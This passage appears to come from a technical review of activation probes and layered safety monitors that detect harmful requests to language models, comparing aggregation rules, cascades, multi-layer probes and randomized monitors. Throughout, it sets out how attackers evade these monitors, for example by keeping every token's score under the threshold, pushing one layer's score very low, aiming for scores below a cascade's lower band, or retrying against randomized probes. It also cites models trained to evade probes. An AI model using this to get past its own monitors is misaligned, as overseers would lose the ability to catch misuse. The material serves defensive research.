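Kramár and colleagues compared most of these rules on prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read the prompt but not the response. The linear probes scored each activation directly, while the others first passed it through a small neural network.

The main training set had 3,175 prompts, none of them long. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to the model's limit. The researchers built them by surrounding an ordinary coding request or an attack with code from several open-source projects. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. When choosing the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

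| Probe and rule | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in the red-teaming set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Attention in rolling windows (selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Same training, MultiMax in use | 1.7% | 1.9% | 23.0% |
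| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |

The first two rows are consistent with dilution. The linear mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe did only slightly better, missing 88%. In the paper's results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, although the text attributes the probe's trouble with long prompts to false alarms.

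Adding long prompts to the training data almost eliminated these misses, as expected if the probe could learn much larger attention weights, but training took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe, which takes the maximum over attention-weighted windows of ten tokens, did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

The probes that missed the fewest disguised attacks also raised many false alarms. The attention probe that switched to MultiMax after training missed 3.9% of the red-teaming set, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The moving-average probe flagged 75% of the cybersecurity conversations. A monitor that flags most discussion of security will catch most attacks, even well-disguised ones. Each probe in the table has its own threshold, so we can't tell from these figures which rule would miss the fewest attacks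 at an equal false positive rate.

In the fifth row, using MultiMax on a probe trained with rolling windows nearly halved the misses in the red-teaming set compared with the selected probe. False alarms on long prompts rose only from 1.2% to 1.9%, and overall error was slightly lower. The researchers preferred the selected probe because its results varied much less between training runs. The overall difference between the two probes was not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence for choosing either.

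The number of heads may also matter. MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the default version. Extra heads also raised this false alarm rate from 1.9% to 6.5% when MultiMax was used on probes trained with rolling windows. Each extra head could add another opportunity for a misleading peak to trigger a false alarm, but MultiMax results varied so much between training runs that chance could explain part of the increases.

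The researchers also searched for better rules automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that perform best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. Both designs the researchers examined used a form of MultiMax, and the later one used the lowest scores as well as the highest. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and 27.6% of the red-teaming set. However, the search's feedback included some long prompts, which gave it more information about the problem than ordinary probe training provides.

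All these miss rates depend on how heavily the developer weighs false alarms against missed attacks. When the researchers gave missed attacks one fifth as much weight in an alternative analysis, the selected probe's false alarm rate on short, ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but its miss rate rose from 3% to 10% on long attacks and from 42% to 70% on the red-teaming set. Even 0.2% is four times the flag rate of Anthropic's full system, though Google can send uncertain cases to a language model to check.

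### How adaptive the red-teaming set is

The red-teaming set is the Gemini study's closest approximation of an adaptive attacker, but it is a loose one. A language model wrote one disguised version of each harmful request, and another model checked that the answer was still harmful. The study tested all the probes on the same 431 prompts, so the prompts weren't tailored to each probe's aggregation rule.

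The researchers had first built a more elaborate attacker, which made up to ten attempts and received feedback on whether each had passed the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. It did no better than ten independent first attempts, so this attacker made poor use of the feedback. A more capable attacker, or one with access to the probe's weights, might learn much more.

The selected probe's miss rate would therefore probably be higher than 42% against someone who had studied it. The researchers likewise think their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite arguments that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. Their better rules for combining scores do solve the problem of long prompts, which matters a good deal for ordinary misuse.

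### The best rule depends on the data

Anthropic had already run into the problem of long inputs in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the mean activation of each prompt, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. When it scored prompts with the mean, the probe did worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. When it scored them with the moving average, with the same training, it performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9%. Changing only the aggregation rule therefore improved performance more than a threefold increase in the size of a separate classifier would.

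They chose α = 0.5 because it did best in early experiments. The earlier caveat about their work applies here too, since they did not test the probe against attackers targeting it.

The moving average did much worse in Google's tests, where it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. The two results don't necessarily conflict. In Google's long prompts, the average could peak at any of hundreds of thousands of positions. If Google's implementation followed the published formula, it also averaged raw scores, so a single extreme token could change the average a lot.

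For shorter texts, the best rule depends on where in the text the evidence appears. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared rules on Llama-3.1-8B by ranking accuracy, which is how often an example of the behaviour outscores a counterexample. One task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, where the signs are spread throughout the text. On unfamiliar data, the best mean probe reached 77.4% and the attention probe 75.5%, compared with 68.7% for the better last-token probe.

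The order reversed when the task was to detect sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false belief. The replies in this data followed a template and usually differed only in the final word. A last-token probe did best, at 87.9% on unfamiliar data, and the two mean probes came last because they averaged the crucial word with all the others. The attention probe stayed competitive, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the word that mattered.

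Compliance checking gave a similar result. Sadhu and colleagues' audit found a ranking accuracy of 95.2% for the last token, 88.5% for the maximum and 85.3% for the mean over all tokens. But the last token's lead depended on the layout of the text. When the text ended with the rule instead of the case description, the last token's accuracy fell to 66.8%. This is a problem for any monitor whose operators cannot control how the input ends.

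In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested four rules for combining token scores on responses written by Qwen2.5-32B. On finished responses, the mean had the highest ranking accuracy, 98.2%, and the other three were within two percentage points of it. The rules differed more when the probes scored each response as the model wrote it.

| Rule | Harmful responses caught while streaming | Harmless responses flagged | Typical point of first alarm |
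|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Last token | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling mean | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |

The rolling mean caught about as many harmful responses as the plain mean, but it caught them roughly twice as early and raised about a fifth as many false alarms. Nobody had designed these responses to evade the probes.

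Thresholds can also carry over poorly to new data. For finished responses, Guan and colleagues set each threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on one set of responses, but the rates on the test set ranged from 2.5% for the last token to 6.8% for the rolling mean. The rolling mean also had the highest recall of the four, 92.8%, though some of that must come from the same loose threshold that caused the extra false alarms.

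He and colleagues found smaller differences on short texts. Their rule did best on long exchanges about biological weapons. On more general conversations of about 300 tokens, it trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points on a measure that emphasises low false positive rates. They suggest that short exchanges contain too little text for a sustained pattern to emerge, and that the looser definition of harm in this data may also have contributed.

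A rule that works well with one probe can fail with another, because a probe learns to suit the rule used in training, so a developer has to test the two together. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took probes fitted at the last token and used their highest score over all tokens. Ranking accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by as much as ten points on a test of truthfulness. The paper notes that a direction learned at the last token may mean little elsewhere in the text, so the drop doesn't show that the maximum is a bad rule. In Google's tests, switching to MultiMax after training worked well for the rolling-window probe but badly for the plain attention probe.

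### An attacker who knows the rule

Aggregation can't recover a signal that is missing from every token. With one head, each of these rules gives either a weighted average of the token scores or the highest score, so the result can't exceed the highest token score. (The moving average starts from zero, but this doesn't matter if the threshold is positive.) An attacker who keeps every token's score below the threshold therefore defeats the monitor, whatever the weights are.

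A good rule can still make the attacker's task harder by allowing a lower threshold. In the worked example, a monitor that uses the maximum needs a threshold above 4.5 to avoid flagging the harmless text, which is too high to catch the harmful passage even when it is undisguised. A monitor that uses ten-token means can use a threshold of 0. The attacker then has to change the activations enough to lower every window's mean in the passage from 4 to below 0, while the model still does what the attacker wants. Bailey and colleagues' white-box results suggest that this is often possible, but it takes more than adding harmless text.

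The compliance audit directly compared a fixed attack with an adaptive one. Sadhu and colleagues used their last-token probe to choose the best of five responses from the small model Llama-3.2-1B, and a program then checked whether the chosen response had followed the instructions. The fixed attack had badly misled the probe on short case descriptions, moving its score by 2.2, but here it moved the score by only about 0.1. The probe kept 79% of its advantage over choosing at random. The researchers' explanation is that a small addition can't dominate the last activation when it follows a long and varied response.

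They then gave the attacker white-box access and optimised the attack against the probe itself. On the 20 prompts they tested, the share of chosen responses that passed the check fell from 70% to zero. Length had protected the probe only from an attack that wasn't optimised against it. The test was small and used one simple probe, and the attacker only had to make a bad response outscore the alternatives. It doesn't show how well a rolling-window monitor would hold up against someone who can only send prompts.

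Gupta and Jenner found that monitors using a maximum or attention over tokens remained effective when the model was trained to evade them, while monitors that averaged over tokens did not. Their experiments did not use prompts to evade the monitors.

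## Combining layers, different probes and text classifiers

When an attacker keeps every token's score low, the defender needs scores from another source, such as other layers of the model, other types of probe, or a text classifier. How much the added detectors help depends mainly on whether they miss the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose five probes each miss 30% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that all five miss is

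0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

Now suppose the probes have a common weakness that defeats all five in 20% of attacks, and each one independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each probe still misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% of attacks, so tests of single probes would give the same results as before. But the share that all five miss is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 20%

This is about 80 times as many attacks, and adding more probes with the same weakness would never bring the figure below 20%.

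Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two detectors. If the detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 30%, their joint miss rate is 9% when ρ is 0, 19.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 30% when ρ is 1. In the example with the common weakness, ρ is about 0.58 for any two probes. A second detector still helps at that level, but much less than it would if the misses were independent.

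Combining monitors with low correlation doesn't guarantee a large benefit, though. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that the average correlation between monitors barely predicted the gain from combining them. Weak monitors differed a lot from one another, while competent ones tended to be similar. Choosing monitors that make different errors worked no better than choosing them for skill alone or using the single best monitor.

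Extra detectors also add false alarms. If five probes each have a 1% false positive rate and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined rate is 4.9% if their errors are independent and 5% if they never coincide. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the developer has to lower each probe's rate to 0.2%, which makes each one miss more attacks. If the miss rate per probe rises from 30% to 45%, five independent probes together miss 1.8% of attacks instead of 0.24%, which is still far better than one probe. With the common weakness, however, they miss at least 20%, so most of the benefit is lost.

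The developer could instead require at least two of the five probes to fire. With independent errors and the original thresholds, this gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 3.1%. But an attacker then has to quiet four probes instead of five.

In practice, false alarms can be much harder to predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards, including two probes and a text classifier. They set the threshold of each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. Measurements of each safeguard alone implied that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Even single safeguards set to block 1% of one collection of harmless text blocked a different share of another.

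### Why neighbouring layers fail together

A layer in a language model doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so the activation at layer 16 is

x₁₆ = x₁₅ + u₁₆

Suppose x₁₅ has length 10 and the update u₁₆ has length 2 and is perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity of x₁₅ and x₁₆ is then 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Most of what an attacker changes at layer 15 is therefore still present at layer 16, and probes on the two layers will tend to miss the same attacks. After 16 updates of this kind, all perpendicular to one another, the similarity to x₁₅ falls to 0.78, so probes on distant layers have a better chance of catching attacks that one of them alone would miss.

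*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor built around this idea. Liu, He and colleagues trained a small neural-network probe at every layer, using the last prompt token. They then altered harmful prompts in 16 ways, such as adding a cheerful phrase or presenting the request as fiction, and recorded how often each layer's probe still detected them. Layers whose probes had similar detection rates across these alterations probably miss similar attacks.

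The researchers ranked the layers by how well each one's probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They started with the best layer and went down the list, adding a layer only if its record differed enough from the records of those already chosen. This left between five and eight layers, depending on the model. Sentinel joins the activations from these layers into one vector and feeds it to a small classifier.

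Adjacent layers had very similar records, as expected, and no layer was reliable against every alteration. In Qwen3-4B, for example, early layers detected one alteration well, but the final layers mostly missed it. The selection still included some adjacent layers. For Llama-3.2-3B it chose layers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 20, so even adjacent layers can respond differently enough to pass the test.

Sentinel's accuracy averaged between 90% and 94% on the six models in the main comparison, despite a serious problem with false alarms. On a collection of tweets and other labelled text, the version for Qwen3-4B was 84% accurate, but its other figures imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful and that it flagged nearly all of them, including the harmless ones. At a 1% false positive rate, recall on this collection ranged from 5% to 26% across the models. The training data may be partly responsible,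 because it poorly represents what people ask a chatbot. The harmful examples came from descriptions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones described pleasant scenes at home.

### Informed attacks on several layers

Liu and colleagues also tested Sentinel against an attacker who knew its layers, weights and thresholds. The attack always succeeded when the monitor used only one layer, taking 13 steps on average, but it succeeded at most 58% of the time against the full version, even with 500 steps. Changes that lowered the score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones, so the attacker could not easily lower it in every layer at once.

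This is good evidence that several layers are harder to evade than one. It doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion that white-box attacks are effectively infeasible, since they still succeeded 58% of the time. The true resistance could be lower than this figure suggests, because the researchers did not report the result at a fixed false positive rate, and a monitor that flags too much is harder to evade. It could also be higher, because the attack's published objective only rewards a lower monitor score, so some of the successes may not have produced harmful answers.

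In a second test, the attacker also had to keep the model's activations close to those of a refusal, and this attack consistently failed. But Sentinel doesn't measure that distance, so a real attacker would have no reason to accept the extra restriction.

A monitor that reads several layers can still fail against an adaptive attack. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested HiddenDetect, which compares the activations in a chosen set of layers with a direction associated with refusal. Under such an attack, its recall fell almost to zero. The attacker both evaded the monitor and got harmful output in 78% of cases on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

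*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a more resistant design, RTV. It takes 15 measurements of the refusal direction across several layers and token positions, and flags a prompt if their combination would be unusual for a harmless one. The strongest white-box attacker succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much compute.

The difference may lie in what triggers the alarm. HiddenDetect fires only when a similarity score is too high, so an attacker can lower the score as far as necessary. RTV can fire when its measurements are too high, too low or inconsistent with one another. To make the model comply, an attacker must suppress its tendency to refuse, which can itself make the measurements unusual. But the 7% comes from the team that designed RTV, and other attackers might do better.

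In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), McGuinness and colleagues found that combining probes from four or eight layers reduced evasion by a specially trained model but did not eliminate it.

How a monitor combines its layers also affects what an attacker has to do. The streaming probe from Cunningham and colleagues, described earlier, joins the activations of all layers and applies one linear formula, which is equivalent to giving each layer its own linear score and adding the scores. If three layers score 3, 2 and −6, the total is −1, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 raises no alarm, although two of the layers would have raised one by themselves. An attacker can exploit this by pushing one layer's score very low. Separate alarms for each layer would prevent this but produce more false positives.

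In Anthropic's tests on a fixed collection of attacks, probes that used every layer worked best, and those that used fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. The extra computation is too small to justify limiting a probe to one layer. For an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues at Google did not test all-layer probes.

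### Making probes differ

Instead of probing more layers, a developer can train several probes on the same activations and try to make them rely on different signs of harm. This is difficult because probes trained on the same labels tend to find similar directions.

Probes trained on separate halves of the same data can be nearly identical. The simplest probe uses the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations. Suppose this difference is (4, 1, 1) in one half of the training data and (4.1, 0.9, 1.1) in the other. The two probes then have a cosine similarity above 0.99, even though they share no training examples. Other training methods behave similarly because they all push a probe toward the strongest signal in the data.

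Training probes on different datasets can help if the datasets really differ, for instance if one covers biological weapons and another covers cyberattacks. But each probe will then specialise, so only one may work well on a request for help with a cyberattack, with the others adding little.

Another option is to change the probe's architecture. A small neural network can learn a curved boundary between harmful and harmless activations, whereas a linear probe's boundary is flat. But if both are trained on the same labels, they can end up depending mostly on the same strong signal.

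A developer can also train the probes together and penalise them for pointing in similar directions. The training objective then has two parts:

loss = error on the labels + λ × average similarity between probes

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two parts conflict because the first pulls every probe toward the strongest signal and the second pushes the probes apart. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner found that probes trained with such a penalty still had cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.7, and that going from 16 probes to 128 brought no significant improvement.

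Geometry explains why the extra probes might add so little. Suppose N probes have weight vectors of length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity c. To lower a single probe's score by 1, an activation has to move a distance of 1. The shortest move that lowers all N scores by 1 has length

√(N / (1 + (N − 1)c))

With c = 0.65, the distance is 1.22 for 16 probes and 1.24 for 128, so evading all 128 takes only about a quarter more movement than evading one. If the 16 probes were perpendicular, the distance would rise to 4, but it would still grow only with the square root of the number of probes. Distance is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because an attacker who can only write prompts can't move activations freely, and some directions may be much harder to change than others without spoiling the answer.

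Removing a direction from the data forces a new probe to use something else. If the first probe's weight vector w has length 1, the developer replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − (w·x)w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 3), then w·x = 2 and x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3). x′ has no component along w, the first probe's direction, so a second probe trained on x′ has to use a different signal.

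*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) tested a version of this method that removes the few directions the first classifier relies on most. The second classifier learned a more curved boundary, and the pair was much more robust than two classifiers trained independently. The test used general-purpose classifiers, not activation monitors under attack. In a monitor, the second probe has to work without the best signal, so it will usually miss more attacks than the first at the same false positive rate.

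Of the monitors that could be combined with a probe, an anomaly detector is probably the most different from it. A probe is trained on both harmful and harmless examples, while an anomaly detector is trained only on harmless ones and flags activations that are too far from them. An anomaly detector should therefore flag an activation that evades a probe by moving far across the probe's decision boundary, into a region that ordinary text never reaches.

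Bailey and colleagues found that linear and neural-network probes failed together. They also found that activations that fooled probes did not fool anomaly detectors, but activations that fooled an anomaly detector could also fool probes that read the prompt. Adding an anomaly detector therefore helps against an attacker who has studied only the probe. An attacker who targets the anomaly detector may get past the prompt probe without extra effort, so the pair can be little stronger than the anomaly detector alone. Adding the detector also causes more false alarms, because many unusual requests are harmless.

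### Earlier attempts with image classifiers

Researchers tried many of these ideas on image classifiers before applying them to language models. Attackers made small changes to an image so that a classifier would mislabel it, and the same change often fooled several classifiers. Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), therefore trained classifiers so that the changes most damaging to one would differ from those most damaging to the others. An attacker would then have to find one of the small set of changes that fooled all the classifiers.

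Another method from 2019, adaptive diversity promoting, trained classifiers to agree on the correct label but disagree about which wrong labels were next most likely. It did well in its first tests against attackers with full access. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), later researchers ran attacks with more steps and found it less robust than it first appeared. This is some reason to be cautious about Sentinel's 58% and RTV's 7%, which also come from early tests by the designers. *LOTOS* (2024) proposed a different approach, making the corresponding layers of different classifiers perpendicular to each other.

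### A probe and a text classifier

A text classifier is a more promising partner for a probe because it doesn't use the protected model's activations. To measure how much this difference matters, Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on a model about a third of its size.

They ran all three detectors on the exchanges they had used to test the streaming probe and calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely two detectors agree on the order of the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did, even though the probe had learned from another text classifier's labels, which might have been expected to make it err in the same way.

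The researchers then combined the detectors with a weighted average of their raw scores:

combined score = α × (first score) + (1 − α) × (second score)

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either alone, while combining the two text classifiers gave only a modest gain. The researchers chose α for each pair using the test data, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. This probably matters little for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best weights.

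Like the sum over layers, an average lets an extreme score from one detector override the other's. In the production system, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier 0.45. If the probe scores 3 and the classifier −1, the combined score is 1.2. If an attacker finds wording that lowers the classifier's score to −5, the combined score falls to −0.6, even though the probe still scores 3. But an average can also correct a false alarm from one detector, which was useful here because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

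### Anthropic's two-stage system

To keep costs down, Anthropic's production system calls the text classifier only if the probe's score passes a low threshold. The system then uses the weighted average to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage. That is 55,000 out of every million conversations, and the system would have refused about 500 of them.

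A two-stage system does not multiply miss rates the way a set of parallel alarms does, because an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses a share m₁, and the second misses a share m₂ of what it receives, the system misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

With m₁ = 2% and m₂ = 10%, the two stages together miss 11.8%. Two independent detectors that could each raise the alarm would miss only 0.2%. To save compute this way, the system needs a first stage that misses almost nothing, which is why that stage's threshold is so low. The system benefits from combining different detectors only in the second stage, when it averages their scores.

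The paper compares four systems that paid human attackers tried to break. A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost relative to the first system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and response | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
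| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The system with the probe uses about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage system without it, and about a fortieth as much as the single classifier, but refuses slightly more traffic than either. Part of the saving over the single classifier comes from newer models and better engineering, which had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4 before Anthropic added the probe.

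The evidence that the probe also improved security is much weaker. At the third system's discovery rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and would turn up one or none almost half the time by chance. The results are consistent with either a real improvement or no difference in security. The systems also protected different Claude models.

Results from a bounty programme may also understate what the most determined attackers can do. None of the paid participants found a single method that worked on all eight questions against the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't report a similar success against the system with the probe.

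### The Gemini cascade

Google's researchers tested a different arrangement, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as harmful if it scores above the upper one. Prompts that score in between go to a language model with instructions for detecting cyberattacks, which makes the decision alone. Anthropic's second stage also uses the probe's score in the final decision.

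Kramár and colleagues first tried a band of equal width on either side of the probe's usual threshold. They got better results by setting the band's upper and lower thresholds separately, because false alarms and missed attacks are not equally serious. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade sent it fewer than 10% of prompts. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone did on all prompts, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error again, so the probe must have been right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

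The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. The saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

The cascade's weak point is the lower threshold. On the red-teaming set, Flash alone missed 21% of attacks and the selected probe alone missed 42%, but Flash can correct the probe only when the probe's score falls in the middle band. Prompts that score below the band never reach Flash. An attacker who knows the design would therefore disguise prompts to get very low probe scores, and overall error on a fixed mixture of prompts is a poor measure of how often that would work.

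### Attacks aimed at both detectors

The low correlation between Anthropic's probe and text classifiers was measured on attacks that weren't aimed at the probe. The attackers were probably facing text classifiers at the time, in which case they would have kept the attempts that got past text classifiers and dropped the rest. This could make the text classifiers share more errors than usual without affecting the probe. If attackers tried to evade both, the gap in correlation might shrink or disappear.

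Even detectors that fail independently offer limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose each of two detectors misses 10% of disguises independently, so that 1% get past both. An attacker who tries 100 unrelated disguises has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Independence increases the number of attempts needed for each success, which helps a lot if the service bans accounts after repeated alarms, but much less if the attacker can practise on a good copy of the system.

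The attacker has to keep the answer useful while evading both detectors, and the earlier evidence on obfuscation suggests that this can reduce the model's accuracy on complex tasks. A text classifier that reads the response makes the attack harder, because useful instructions have to appear in some readable form.

Alotaibi and Ahmed provide the most direct test of informed attackers against both kinds of detector, though on two small models from 2023. They distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse:

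- Do separate attacks on each detector succeed with the same harmful requests?
- Do two detectors miss the same prompt?
- How often does an attack on the whole system succeed?

A harmful request might get past the probe in one wording and past the text classifier in another, while no single wording gets past both. Testing each detector separately therefore can't show whether the same wording evades both. Even testing existing wordings against both detectors can't show how well the combination resists attack, because the attacker will look for new wordings once the detectors are working together.

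Most of the association between the safeguards arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. For pairs of safeguards that did not include the text classifier, the correlation between successful requests was 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers attacked the model twice with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had a similar correlation, 0.62. Accounting for how easy each request was to get answered removed 71% of the association between the safeguards. Correlations with the text classifier were close to zero, mainly because it blocked almost everything, which left too little variation to measure.

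The probes gave almost no protection against these attackers. The main attack on Vicuna-7B succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, 73% with a middle-layer probe, 75% with an early-layer probe and 3% with the text classifier. The middle-layer probe had blocked 89% of the same harmful requests when they were sent without the attack. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless datasets apart than at recognising harm, so it had probably learned something about the style or subject of its training data.

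These were simple linear probes on single layers, and better probes might have blocked more prompts. On the other model, Llama 2, the same type of middle-layer probe blocked 49 of 100 optimised prompts, compared with none on Vicuna. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe design that works on one model will work as well on another.

The text classifier's lead also depended on the attack. A second method, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, direct attacks on combinations of safeguards succeeded more often than expected from the separate measurements.

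## Choosing the monitor at random

The monitors described so far treat the same conversation the same way every time, so an attacker who finds wording that evades them can rely on it again. A developer can remove that certainty by randomizing part of the monitor. For each decision, the monitor might randomly select which of several probes to use, which layer to read, which tokens to score, or what threshold to apply.

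Randomization here means making a new random choice for each decision the monitor produces. A developer who picks one probe at random before launch and then uses it on everyone has a fixed, secret monitor. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* uses this kind of monitor, with a secret key that stays the same across requests. An attacker may gradually learn a fixed choice, but when each choice is drawn independently, past choices give no information about the next one.

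### A game with two probes

Suppose a developer has two probes, A and B, and an attacker has two ways of disguising a request. The first always evades A and evades B 20% of the time. The second does the reverse.

| Evasion rate | Always A | Always B | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Second disguise | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Third disguise (added below) | 70% | 70% | 70% |

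If the developer always uses A, the attacker chooses the first disguise and always succeeds. If the developer tosses a coin for each request, each disguise evades the monitor 60% of the time. An uneven mix is worse for the developer. For example, if the developer draws A 70% of the time, the first disguise succeeds 76% of the time. The attacker can also guarantee a 60% success rate by tossing a coin between the disguises, so neither side can improve on that figure.

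If the attacker also has a third disguise that evades either probe 70% of the time, no mixture of A and B changes that disguise's success rate, so the evasion rate rises to 70%. Randomization can't push evasion below the rate of the best single attack on the whole pool.

Most of the theory comes from work on image classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) let both attacker and defender randomize and proved that the game always has at least an approximate equilibrium, where neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. These proofs don't establish how much randomizing helps.

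Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked it out exactly for two classifiers, assuming that each attack either fools a given classifier or doesn't. In terms of probes, let a and b be the shares of requests on which an attacker can evade A and B. Let d be the share on which the attacker can evade either probe, but no single wording evades both. An even draw then has an evasion rate of

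(a + b − d) / 2

This is lower than the better probe's rate only if d is larger than the difference between a and b. With a = 60%, b = 70% and d = 40%, the even draw lowers evasion to 45%. If d is only 5%, evasion is 62.5%, and the developer should use A alone.

When the monitor is chosen at random from N equally good probes, the evasion rate can't fall below the rate for one probe divided by N. If an attacker can evade each of five probes on 90% of requests, random choice could at best lower the evasion rate to 18%, and only if no wording ever evades two of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect this bound to be hard to reach in practice, because attacks on one classifier tend to work on others. Probes that read the same model also have correlated failures.

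A weak probe in the pool also lowers recall, because it is sometimes drawn instead of a better one. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked none of 300 prompts that an attacker had optimised on one of their models. A pool that drew evenly between this probe and one other would block, on average, half as many of those prompts as the other probe would alone.

Random thresholds would not have helped that probe either. The highest score among the 300 prompts was −10.5, and the threshold was −5.2, so moving the threshold up or down by as much as five points would have caught none of them. In general, a prompt that scores below the lowest threshold in the range evades the monitor whichever threshold is drawn. A fixed threshold at the bottom of the range would force the attacker to score just as low, though it would raise more false alarms.

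A monitor that scores only a random sample of tokens can miss even undisguised attacks. If it scores each token with 10% probability, it skips an entire 20-token harmful passage 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

A developer could combine these choices, so that thirty layers, 1,000 token samples and ten thresholds make 300,000 possible monitors. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a huge number of random choices may not make a defence much harder to attack, because an attack that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest. That could happen here, since many of the monitors would read neighbouring layers, whose activations are nearly the same.

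### What happens when the attacker tries again

Suppose an attack fools four of five probes, and the monitor draws one probe for each request. Each attempt has an 80% chance of passing. If the attacker sends the same request three times, then

chance that at least one attempt passes = 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99%

chance that at least one attempt raises an alarm = 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The monitor could instead draw one probe at random for each account and keep using it for that account. The attack then always evades detection on four accounts in five and is always caught on the rest. A monitor that runs all five probes catches the attack every time.

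| | At least one of three attempts passes | At least one of three raises an alarm | Ten attempts in a row pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw for each request | 99% | 49% | 11% |
| One draw per account | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| All five probes | 0% | 100% | 0% |

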